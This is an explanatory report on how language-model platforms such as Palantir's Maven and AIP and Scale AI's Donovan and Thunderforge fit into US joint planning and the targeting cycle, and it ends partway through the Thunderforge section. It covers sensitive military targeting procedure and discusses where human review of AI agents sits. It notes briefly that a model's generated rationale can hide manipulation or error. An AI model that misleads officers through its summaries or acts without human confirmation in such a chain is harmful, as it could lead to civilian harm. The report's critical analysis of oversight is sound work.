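# Language-model platforms in US military planning and targeting: Palantir AIP and Maven, Donovan and Thunderforge

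## Military planning, targeting and language models: the background

The US armed forces plan operations and choose targets through staff procedures that require many people and much reading and writing. Several software platforms now use commercial language models for that work. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and write, and it can also call other software. The platforms give it access to military data, maps and planning tools.

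The largest of these platforms is Palantir's Maven Smart System (Maven), the Pentagon's main software for intelligence, targeting and command. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War in its releases since 2025. Maven's users reach language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Scale AI's Donovan lets officials use language models and agents on government data, including classified data. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. Scale AI also leads Thunderforge, which applies agents to planning for a whole theater of operations. Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan military systems and present options to commanders.

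### Planning an operation

A joint force combines units from more than one service, and its staff plan by a standard procedure, the joint planning process. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary of the doctrine, lists seven steps. The first is initiation. In the second, mission analysis, the staff work out what their superiors want done, with what forces and under what limits. They then develop courses of action, which are candidate plans stating who does what, where, when and with which means. The staff wargame the candidates against likely enemy responses and compare them, the commander approves one, and the staff turn it into a plan or order. The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* gives almost the same list, with an assessment of the plan at the end. According to NDU Press (2017), the National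 Defense University's publisher, the core steps stay the same whether the staff are planning a long campaign, a contingency or a response to a crisis with little time.

Planning shapes targeting well before anyone picks a target. According to *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, the commander's concept of operations sets the targeting priorities, the effects wanted in each stage of the operation and the restrictions on weapons. The staff's plans directorate develops, compares and recommends courses of action, and the commander approves one. A language model that drafts courses of action can therefore influence what the force later attacks, even though drafting is far removed from the use of weapons.

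### The joint targeting cycle

The manual became public through a Freedom of Information Act release. Only holders of a military access card can read the current editions on planning and targeting, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a March 2025 chart. The 2018 text is still a sound guide to the structure, because the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same phases under the same names. Details have probably changed, since the 2018 manual was based on version B of the companion instruction on target development and the school now teaches from version D.

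The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. The process has six phases, which may overlap.

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The commander states what the operation must achieve, here perhaps to stop the enemy's armoured units from moving. Guidance follows on which targets come first, what counts as an adequate identification, which actions the force may take, and who may validate targets or approve lists on the commander's behalf.
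2. Target development and prioritisation. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system of wells, pipelines, refineries and stores, and look for the parts that the enemy can least spare. They open an electronic folder on the depot. A board then validates it, which means checking that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The depot joins the list of valid targets, and later, if someone nominates it, a draft list in order of priority for the coming period.
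3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out where the depot is vulnerable, which weapons or non-lethal means would have the desired effect, whether each option is feasible, and what else it would damage. This phase includes the formal estimate of collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment. Planners pair aircraft, munitions and sensors with targets. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft priority list, and tasking orders go out to the units.
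5. Mission planning and force execution. The unit plans its mission in detail, confirms that the depot is still a valid target in the expected place, and strikes it.
6. Combat assessment. Analysts estimate the damage to the depot, the performance of the munitions and any collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again.

The priority list can hold more targets than the force can engage, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line doesn't guarantee that any given target will or won't be engaged, but it makes the ranking matter, because software that only reorders a list of valid targets can move a depot across the line.

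The military keeps a no-strike list alongside its target lists. It covers places and objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A building can lose its protection if the enemy puts it to military use, and can regain it when the enemy leaves. An outdated list, and any software that consults it, can therefore be wrong about which sites are protected.

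### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting. The staff know it exists, prepare a folder and either schedule an attack or keep one ready until the commander calls for it. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that comes out of hiding or a known target nobody expected to be within reach.

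For dynamic targeting, which takes place within phase five, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect a possible target, and operators establish its identity and exact position and keep it under observation. In the "target" step, the staff validate the target, resolve restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a means of attack and obtain approval. The engaging unit then receives the order, strikes and reports the first results. Planned targets pass through the same steps, mostly to confirm decisions the staff already made.

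The same general standards of intelligence apply in both cases, but the Joint Chiefs accept that a dynamic target may have a less detailed file before the strike. A language model's mistakes are also harder to catch when the target is dynamic. If the model misreads a document about the depot three weeks before the attack, several people have a chance to notice. If it misreads a report about the launcher, there may be only minutes to find the mistake, and the people who might catch it are busy with the rest of the sequence.

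### Who does what

Intelligence staff develop the targets, manage the list of candidates and maintain the no-strike list. Operations staff manage the lists of valid targets and the rules of engagement, and run the current battle. A weaponeer calculates the type and quantity of weapons needed to produce the desired effect on a target. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces for legal compliance, but only as an adviser. The commander approves the priority list or delegates that power. If the likely collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

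*What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a March 2026 Defense One article about the US command for the Middle East, gives a plainer account of the process, taken from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. The commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list, a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, a lawyer explains the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for air units. This is a good short summary, but it includes the lawyer at only one step, whereas the Joint Chiefs of Staff want legal advice available throughout planning and execution.

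In either version, the decision to strike consists of several decisions. Someone validates the depot as a target, someone approves its place on the list, and someone orders the attack and can still call it off. When a company says that a human makes the decision, it may mean any of these. The assurance means much less if it refers only to the last one and software has prepared everything the person sees.

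### From computer vision to language models

Every phase of the targeting cycle involved software before language models. By 2018 targeting staff had shared databases for target folders, programs that paired weapons with targets, and automatic exchange of assessment reports, though no single tool covered the whole process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classed all of this as "decision support technology" and told commanders to automate where possible, but warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise. Their example was a planner who accepts a risk based on weather data that has passed from machine to machine, is out of date, and has not been seen by a forecaster.

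The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, under the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. It began with the problem that US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, which left some footage entirely unreviewed. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. "Maven" can mean either the wider programme, which includes the work on recognising targets in imagery, or the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the results. Much press coverage does not distinguish between the two, though CSIS does.

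The early work relied on computer vision models that detect objects in images or video. Developers typically train such a model on labelled pictures of the things they want found. Given an image, the model draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label, such as "truck". It can miss a truck or mistake a bus for one, and testers can count these errors by running the model on pictures whose contents they already know.

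A language model can handle a far wider range of tasks, but its output is harder to score because most of what a staff officer might ask has no answer key. It is trained on web pages, books and computer code, and it answers almost any request by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It can summarise forty reports on a depot or draft three ways of attacking it, but it can also state something false in the same confident prose.

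In Maven, language models work on the output of computer-vision models. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. A bus mislabelled as a military vehicle can then become part of a written description of military traffic, where the reader no longer sees the image.

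Accounts differ on how much the language model contributes. Batir also credited language models with helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One described Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven was using in early 2026, as an add-on to a system whose data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. According to Joshi, Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped to coordinate the other modules. These descriptions may both be accurate for different users, but they differ on how directly the model contributes to a strike. Many reports from the 2026 war with Iran that "Maven" found or struck a target therefore leave unclear what the language model did.

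### How a platform gives a model a military job

The weights of a commercial language model, the numbers set during training, contain no secret target folders or current aircraft positions. An orchestration platform usually leaves those weights unchanged and builds the military function around them from data retrieval, tool calls, permissions and workflow.

Suppose a staff officer asks such a platform which aircraft could reach a depot within two hours, and whether anything on the no-strike list lies within 500 metres of it. The platform sends the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for the depot's record. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the coordinates. The model then makes further calls to an aircraft database, a route calculator and the no-strike list, and the platform adds each result to the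 model's input. Finally, the model replies that two aircraft qualify, the nearer one needs 70 minutes, and a clinic stands 300 metres north of the depot.

The route calculator did the arithmetic, the databases held the facts, and the model chose the searches, set their terms and put the results into words. The answer could be wrong because the no-strike list is old, because the model searched within 50 metres when the officer asked for 500, or because it left the clinic out of its summary. In each case the officer would see an answer that doesn't mention the clinic, and could tell which error had occurred only if the platform also showed the records and searches behind it.

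Permissions determine what the model can access and change. A well-built platform checks the officer's access rights before each search, so the model cannot retrieve a file that the officer may not read. A model with read-only tools can only return an answer, but the same model can nominate the depot for the priority list if it has a tool that fills in target nominations. The workflow then determines whether a person must approve the nomination, who that person is, and what they see before approving it.

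Testing a language model on its own shows only part of what a platform built on it will do, and replacing the model can leave the platform's military function largely unchanged. Palantir presents its software as able to work with many models, according to CSIS, and its commercial customers choose from a catalogue of models.

Claims about these platforms are easier to judge if we ask which of the six phases the model acts in and whether it informs, recommends or executes. It informs when it tells the officer about the clinic. It recommends when it ranks the two aircraft or proposes the depot ahead of a bridge. It executes when its tool call changes something outside the conversation, such as an entry on a target list or an order to a unit. Much execution is clerical and harmless. Informing can be riskier, because an officer who never learns of the clinic may approve the strike in phase four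 with every human check formally in place.

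## Palantir's documents and demonstrations

Palantir has published a good deal about AIP, mostly for commercial customers, and much less about Maven. The public material consists of technical documentation, brochures, a 2023 video and a talk that the Pentagon's AI chief gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. It is good evidence of how the software works but poor evidence of how officers use it, because demonstrations are staged to succeed and documented features may go unused for years.

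The commercial manuals are relevant to Maven because Palantir's general platform powers it, according to unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. However, the version on classified networks may be older than the public one or have some features switched off.

### The ontology

Palantir's platform keeps its data in what the company calls an ontology, a structured record of real things, the links between them and the actions users may take on them. In *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, divides every decision into data, logic and action. Data are objects with properties and links. Logic is calculations, such as a forecast or a route. Actions change either the record or another system that it updates.

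In a military ontology, a fuel depot would be an object with coordinates, a type and a date of last observation. Links would connect it to satellite images, intelligence reports and a nearby clinic. The available actions might include nominating the depot as a target or sending a drone to look at it. Maven has its own version, the "Maven Ontology", and a mapping application called Gaia, according to Blaze Media's *Inside the Pentagon-Palantir 'digital twin' unleashed on Iran in Epic Fury* (2026), an opinion essay that draws on a one-page Palantir description of the product.

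Much of Maven's value comes from this record, with or without a language model. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

A language model working from the ontology uses data that people and other software have already sorted and labelled. This makes its searches quick and precise, but the model also passes on any mistakes in that data. If a bus is mislabelled as a military vehicle, every search for military vehicles will return it.

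Krishnaswamy illustrates the design with a fictional manufacturer, Titan Industries, that loses a supplier of material for surgical masks. A language-model agent searches the company's records, reads reports on how staff handled earlier shortages, runs the company's allocation models and proposes a plan. The platform holds the plan in a "scenario", a separate part of the ontology where an analyst can examine the consequences before anything changes. Once the analyst approves, the software updates the warehouse and production systems. A staff officer choosing between courses of action could follow much the same process, which is presumably why the same product sells to both companies and militaries.

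### The tools a model can call

The model reaches the ontology through tools, and Palantir's documentation page *Tools* lists six current types. The most basic, the object query, searches the record. Whoever builds the agent chooses which object types and properties the model may search. The model can then filter the results, count them and follow links from one object to another.

A function tool runs ordinary software, such as a route calculator. Krishnaswamy argues that deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same input, should complement the language model, whose output can vary. An agent uses the newest published version of a function unless its builder specifies an older one. An update to the route calculator can therefore change the agent's answers even if nobody has changed the agent.

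Action tools let the model edit the ontology, for example by changing an object's status. The builder can set the edit to happen automatically or only after the user confirms it. Command tools let the model operate another Palantir application for the user. Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio* gives the examples of moving a Gaia map to a location and drawing a polygon on it. By default, commands do not run automatically, and the user sees a request to approve or reject each one.

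By default the model also sets a command's parameters, but the builder can fix them in advance or take them from a variable in the application. Who sets the colour of a polygon hardly matters, but if a command searched for hospitals around a target, a careful builder would not let the model set the search radius.

Of the two remaining tool types, one updates a variable in the application and the other lets the agent pause to ask the user for clarification. Palantir offers two ways of calling tools, and the faster one, which can run several tools at once, doesn't support the clarification tool or commands. A builder who chooses it therefore loses the tool designed for checking what the user meant, although the model can still include a question in its ordinary reply.

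The software can start work without anyone typing a question. According to Palantir's *AIP features*, an application called Automate continuously monitors for user-defined conditions and responds when they occur. It works with language-model functions and can either apply the resulting edits or hold them for a person to review. In a military setting, the condition could be a new detection near a border.

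AIP lets customers control precisely where people review its agents' work. In Krishnaswamy's example, the agents can by default only prepare an action and hand it to a person. But Titan can let them complete "trusted, well-worn" processes without review, and can widen or narrow that freedom at any time. A general assurance about the product therefore cannot show where people intervene at a particular command.

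### Models, permissions and logs

Commercial customers can choose from many language models. Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists commercial models including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and open models including Llama. Customers can also connect their own models. Palantir says the outside providers do not retain the data that passes through their models or train on it.

Maven's users have had much less choice, because few companies had put models on classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to the spring of 2026, before the Pentagon moved to replace it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (September 2026) that the department would adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data. Customising could mean further training,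 which changes a model's weights, or only connecting the model to the data, as AIP already does.

The platform applies the same access rules to agents as to people. Palantir says that access depends on the user's role, the security marking on the data and the purpose of the work. It also describes a log of every action by a person or an agent, which can be used to trace a chain of actions step by step. Krishnaswamy adds that the ontology records when someone made a decision, through which application and on which version of the data.

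After a mistaken strike, an investigator could use such a log to find out whether the no-strike list was outdated or the search was badly set up. Users can also open a view of the model's reasoning beneath each response, but the model generates that text too, so the record of the actual searches is better evidence.

The public documents do not establish how long a military customer keeps such records or who may read them. Palantir gives agents that use commands a "retention window" that expires after 24 hours of inactivity, but its description of the window does not specify what expires. The window may cover only the conversation, since Palantir describes the audit log separately.

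Palantir also sells a testing application, AIP Evals, that lets customers write test cases, compare models and measure how much the answers vary from run to run. It would be the natural tool for measuring how often an agent misses the clinic. None of these documents includes results for a military function.

### Language-model tools in Maven

The unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed lists six basic capabilities of Maven. Users can manage the battlespace, manage targets, plan and carry out deliberate operations with the help of AI, work with computer-vision detections, share intelligence with allies and use generative AI. Language models provide the last of these and are part of at least one other, but much of the rest could exist without them.

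Three of the tools CSIS names correspond to commercial products. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask a model to analyse them. Its public counterpart, AIP Threads, needs no technical set-up, and Palantir says users drag in files and type a request. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and test functions that use a language model, without writing code. For example, an intelligence section could build a function that reads each incoming report, extracts any mention of a fuel depot and adds it to the right object.

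The fourth tool, Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature, helps US officers share intelligence with allies. Someone must check each document against foreign disclosure rules before officers can pass it on, and this is slow. The feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and sends releasable products to partners. It includes a policy library that runs on a language model. This work is far removed from decisions to strike, but a mistake could expose a source or leave an ally without a warning.

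These assistants can also use output from other companies' software. In a March 2026 blog post that CSIS summarises, Palantir described how object detections from an external AI system entered Maven, where agents could use them for questions in ordinary language. In another example, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. Such a recommendation is closer to targeting than a document summary is, but it is unclear from the published account whether the agent was recommending another look or an attack.

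In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that Maven can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or potential courses of action. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war with Iran, so it is unclear whether the military used Maven this way there.

The one figure for how much language models speed up targeting comes from an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to CSIS, the official told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figures without a method or a baseline, so they deserve little weight until someone supplies both.

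### The 2023 demonstration

Palantir released its best-known demonstration, of AIP for Defense, in the spring of 2023. In it, Palantir advertised a product that would link language models with "computer vision, advanced position and navigation, effects pairing, and simulation" (quoted in Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Effects pairing means matching a target with a suitable weapon or other means. The language model was one part of the product from the beginning, alongside older kinds of military software.

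Palantir's demonstration video follows a military operator monitoring activity in eastern Europe. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces, according to VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*. The operator types a request for more details. AIP displays satellite imagery, and a separate object-detection model finds a tank in it, according to *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

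The operator then asks what unit this might be. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a version in which the answer, based on the pattern of equipment, is an armoured battalion. Next the operator has AIP send an MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone, and its video confirms the tank.

The operator then asks for three courses of action. The system proposes a fighter jet, long-range artillery or an infantry team with shoulder-launched missiles. The operator sends the options up the chain of command, and the commander approves the infantry. AIP generates a battle plan with a route to the tank. Finally, the commander orders an electronic-warfare specialist to jam the enemy's communications.

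*Battlefield Chat* identifies three language models in the demonstration: Flan-T5XL with 3 billion parameters, Dolly-v2-12b with 12 billion and GPT-NeoX-20B with 20 billion. They had been trained further on a dataset that Palantir did not specify. All three were openly available and small even for the time, and *Battlefield Chat* objects that such models invent facts and fail at basic arithmetic. The arithmetic problem matters much less where a route calculator does the sums, and the models that Maven used by 2026 were far more capable. Invented facts are most a concern for the question about the enemy unit, where the model interprets evidence and no database holds the answer. The video shows only one such question, with a plausible reply, so it doesn't establish how often the replies would be right.

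CSIS treats the scenario as an illustration of capabilities that Palantir was then planning, but it has since been used as evidence about Claude. NDTV, summarising a March 2026 WIRED report on Palantir's demonstrations and Pentagon records, lists the guess about the enemy unit and the choice of responses among the things that Claude does. That sequence closely matches the 2023 video. Palantir released the video more than a year before it announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, so the video cannot show what Claude did for anyone.

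NDTV also describes a 2025 demonstration in which Claude produced an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike. The task was to collect and summarise information about a past event, and nobody in the demonstration had to choose a target.

### Maven's targeting workflow

Stanley gave the fullest public view of Maven itself in a ten-minute talk at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference, in March 2026. An unofficial transcript, Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, also lists what appeared on the screen. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* quotes some of the same passages with small differences, so the transcript is a fair guide to the talk's substance but not to its exact wording.

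The sequence begins on a map. A computer-vision model has drawn a box around a vehicle in drone video. The user clicks three times to turn the detection into an entry on a target board, a step Stanley describes as happening "magically". As work proceeds, the entry moves across columns headed deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete.

The user then asks for ways to attack the target. Maven compares the available aircraft, artillery and other assets and ranks them. CSIS says it compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, and Flecto also lists munitions and the match between missile and target. Users can adjust the criteria. In the demonstration the best match was an asset called STRYKER1, which would take 4 minutes and 23 seconds to reach the target. The user selects an asset, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensors. The display then shows the target as more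 than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage.

Stanley calls the ranking step "course of action generation", but in joint planning a course of action is a whole candidate plan for an operation. Stanley uses the term for pairing one asset with one target, which an algorithm can do by scoring each asset on numbers such as minutes and fuel. None of the published steps requires a language model, and Stanley never mentions one in the transcript. A news report that Maven "generates courses of action" may therefore refer to either this ranking or the drafting that the Pentagon spokesperson described.

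The demonstrated sequence omits target validation and the estimate of collateral damage. Three clicks put an entry on a list, but the demonstration does not show the people who would review it. None of the listed ranking criteria measures expected harm to civilians, so staff have to account for that separately before anyone acts on the best match.

Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) fills some of the gap by describing a very similar board, though it doesn't name Maven. Customers define the stages and set the approvals that sensitive targets require. The software lists changes to each target, warns users when intelligence is going out of date and can connect to a no-strike list. Users see only the stages they have permission to see, so an imagery analyst might see targets under investigation and targets awaiting approval, but nothing later. This protects secrets, but it may also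 prevent an analyst who doubted an identification from noticing that the target has moved on to execution.

Stanley's main argument was about workflow. Project Maven began on the theory that giving AI to troops would be enough, and it built good detection models. An exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then showed that the operations centre ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, so faster detections only reached the next bottleneck sooner. By Stanley's account, connecting the data and systems took seven years, replaced eight or nine separate systems and cut a process from hours to minutes. In September Defense One quoted Stanley's count as "six, eight, ten" systems, which suggests that these figures are rough estimates. Still, if the argument is right, most of the gain in speed came from integration, and language models were added late to a system that was already fast.

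According to Al-Monitor (2026), language models opened Maven to a much wider range of people by letting them ask questions in ordinary language. That can change who does the work as well as how fast it goes. An officer who could never have written a database query can now search thousands of detections, but may be less able to tell when a search has gone wrong.

### Automation up to a single approval

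*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and a demonstration in London. It reports that parts of the platform can be so automated that a person only approves the target and the software makes every other connection between the sensor and the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on.

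In another example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a data link that carries standardized messages between military aircraft, ships and ground units. The pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. A Palantir representative presented this as part of an automated strike "that works".

Both examples keep a "human in the loop", but the remaining human step comes at different points. The soldier with the tablet approves the target before the order goes out, and may be close enough to see it. The pilot acts at the end, when the target data is already in the fire-control computer. The pilot can refuse to fire, but has little time and probably little information to judge whether the vehicle is a launcher or a bus.

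Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop and that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. This matches the commercial documentation, in which the customer decides where review takes place. The Janes report concerns Palantir's general platform and draws partly on the experience of European forces, so it does not establish that US forces have set up Maven this way. Neither example depends on a language model, since detectors, databases and standard messages are enough to build such a chain.

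### One request from detection to assessment

The table shows how the parts fit together in an invented case, in which a missile launcher comes out of hiding and the staff have perhaps half an hour to deal with it. It shows whether a language model, other software or a person does each step, and gives the matching step in dynamic targeting. It also gives the phase of the joint targeting cycle in which the same work would fall for a planned target.

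| Step | Who or what performs it | Dynamic targeting | Phase for a planned target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector finds a vehicle in drone video and labels it a launcher | Computer vision | Find | 2 |
| An analyst checks the video, keeps the drone on the vehicle and adds it to the target board | Person | Fix, track | 2 |
| The analyst asks what recent reports mention launchers nearby; an agent chooses the search terms and summarises the results | Language model, with a fixed database search | Fix | 2 |
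| An officer asks which protected sites lie within 500 metres; an agent writes the query and words the answer | Language model, with a fixed database search | Target | 2 and 3 |
| A recommender ranks the available assets by time, distance and fuel | Fixed algorithm | Target | 3 and 4 |
| An agent drafts a comparison of the best two options | Language model | Target | 4 |
| Staff validate the target, estimate collateral damage and take legal advice; the commander approves an option | People, with specialist software | Target | 2 to 4 |
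| The platform sends the order in a standard format | Fixed software | Engage | 5 |
| The pilot releases the weapon | Person | Engage | 5 |
| An analyst judges the damage from new imagery; an agent drafts the report | Person and language model | Assess | 6 |

The public demonstrations of Maven include detection, the target board, ranking, the order and the assessment. The language model's steps are reconstructed from the features that CSIS and the Pentagon spokesperson described, and a given headquarters might use all of these steps or none.

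The chain from detection to strike would still run without the language model. Staff would read the reports and search the no-strike list themselves, which would take longer, and with half an hour available they might skip some of it. In this case the model influences the strike almost entirely through what the commander knows when approving it. The agent's two answers provide information, but its comparison of the options can amount to a recommendation, particularly if the commander reads only the first one.

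The model doesn't execute anything here because nobody has given it a tool for sending the order. AIP's public documentation describes no technical barrier to building such a tool, and an action tool can run with or without confirmation. Any restriction would have to come from the customer's settings or from the rules that bind the people who choose those settings.

The number of those people is growing. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said that users had built nearly 50 applications in the alliance's version and that he expected hundreds of builders by the end of that year. The US version offers its users the same kind of tools. Even a complete set of Palantir's manuals would therefore not show which agents a particular headquarters has built, what actions they may take or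 when they wait for a person.

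## Published accounts of Donovan and Thunderforge

Like Palantir's AIP, Scale AI's Donovan lets customers build agents and connect them to their own data. Scale AI named it after Major General "Wild Bill" Donovan, who ran the main US intelligence service of the Second World War. The company also leads Thunderforge, a separate project for the Defense Innovation Unit. Most public information on both comes from Scale's own pages and from press reports of announcements. These sources explain the design reasonably well but include almost no results.

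### Donovan's functions

According to Scale AI's product page, *Donovan*, users can upload files, connect cloud storage or draw on outside databases such as GDELT, a continuously updated record of world events taken from news reports. In the sample agent shown there, the software retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question, a second program ranks them, and a language model writes an answer from the best ones. Users can build such an agent without programming, by writing instructions in ordinary language. The sample agent is instructed to act as a military intelligence analyst and always cite sources.

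An officer can use a citation to check whether a report mentions a fuel depot. The citation won't show that the search missed a second report saying the depot has moved, though Donovan has a separate agent, Exhaustive Search, for finding every relevant document. Citations are more dependable if ordinary software attaches them than if the model writes them, since a model can cite a document that doesn't support its claim. The sample agent relies at least partly on instructing the model to write them.

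Scale also advertises "transparent detailed reasoning" that helps users understand how an agent reached its answer. Scale AI's position paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) is more cautious and a better guide for Donovan's users. It warns that a convincing rationale can hide manipulation or error, and says users should rely on tested behaviour and independent checks.

Customers can also start from ready-made agents. Mission Analyst writes operational reports, and Flashpoint Chat monitors threats. Two others are more closely related to targeting. Address Extraction pulls locations out of intelligence text, and finding the location of an enemy depot, for example, is part of target development. Artillery Capabilities analyses capabilities and produces "mission announcements", which Scale does not define. As described, all four agents only provide information to their users.

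In an early demonstration, Donovan generated three courses of action for a maritime scenario. Neither this demonstration nor Palantir's 2023 video can show whether experienced planners would have chosen any of the options, or whether the model left out a better one.

### Models and networks

Donovan's customers can choose their language model and host. They can also use Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model adapted for military use, or have Scale train a model further for a particular task. The product page illustrates the choice by comparing two open models. The larger, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scores 0.91 for factual accuracy and 0.14 for hallucination, the invention of facts. The smaller, a Gemma model with 7 billion, scores 0.81 and 0.24 but answers faster. Scale doesn't say what questions it used or how it defined the scores. If the hallucination score is the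 share of answers that contain invented facts, even the better model's rate is about one in seven. Both models were old by late 2026, so the figures are mainly useful as an example of the comparison a customer should make.

Scale AI treats the choice of model as secondary. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post on the company's site, Mohamed argues that government customers replace their models every few months and that the model is the smallest part of a deployment. Yet Scale also sells further training of open models. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes this training, including some for a Department of War customer that wants to speed up intelligence work.

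Scale still uses the Donovan name. Harris (2026), Scale's head of defence, lists Donovan in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* among the products that Pentagon organisations can buy, and says it is available on the department's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. Harris calls it a "decision-making platform" but says its job is to turn large amounts of unstructured data into insights and decision support, which fits the published functions much better.

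Donovan is only part of Scale's military business. A slide deck from Scale AI (2024) lists Donovan separately from work on automatic target recognition, and Harris says Scale's staff label imagery for systems that help recognise targets. Scale therefore contributes to targeting through computer vision, regardless of how its customers use Donovan.

### The Thunderforge contract

The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for proposals in August 2024. DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* quotes the unit's complaint that joint planners must combine information from many sources, weigh several courses of action and write detailed orders, often under great time pressure. The unit wanted software that could summarise the information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action against likely enemy moves, and compare the advantages and risks of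 each course. Staff had to be able to review, change and compare the software's output.

Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes the information planners need: unit readiness, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and seaports can bear, stocks of ammunition and spare parts, and the latest locations of potential targets. Much of this sits in old systems that don't work together, and staff can spend hundreds of hours collecting it before they analyse anything.

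The unit announced its choice of Scale in March 2025. It did not disclose the value of the prototype contract, according to Defense One (2025). The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead in a conflict with China, and European Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that other commands could follow if the technology met expectations.

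Scale leads the project and supplies the agents. Its main partners are Microsoft, which provides language models, and Anduril, a defence technology company. Breaking Defense reported that both Microsoft and Scale had developed the models, but the unit's release, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, refers to models "enabled by Microsoft". That wording could cover models from other developers that Microsoft hosts. None of these accounts includes a model's name.

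Anduril's contribution is less clear. Defense One describes Anduril's Lattice software as combining data from drones and other sensors for faster combat operations, while IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* says the company provides modelling. A link to Lattice could give planners the current positions of forces and connect theater planning with software designed for combat. But in January 2026 Scale still described using live sensor data in planning as a future capability, so Thunderforge's agents were probably not using Lattice this way.

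The 2024 solicitation allowed for a follow-on production contract, possibly much larger than the prototype, but neither Scale nor the unit appears to have announced one by December 2026. The agreement that Harris describes is with a different body, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) discusses that office's recent rebranding. Any part of the department can use the Scale agreement to order any of the company's products without a new competition, so a command could buy planning agents under it without a contract that carries the Thunderforge name.

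### How agents work on a plan

According to Scale AI, Thunderforge has three layers: one where planners type requests in ordinary language, one where agents call other software and combine its responses, and one where simulation models calculate how a plan might turn out. One of the first simulators in the system is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It runs faster than real time and covers operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare.

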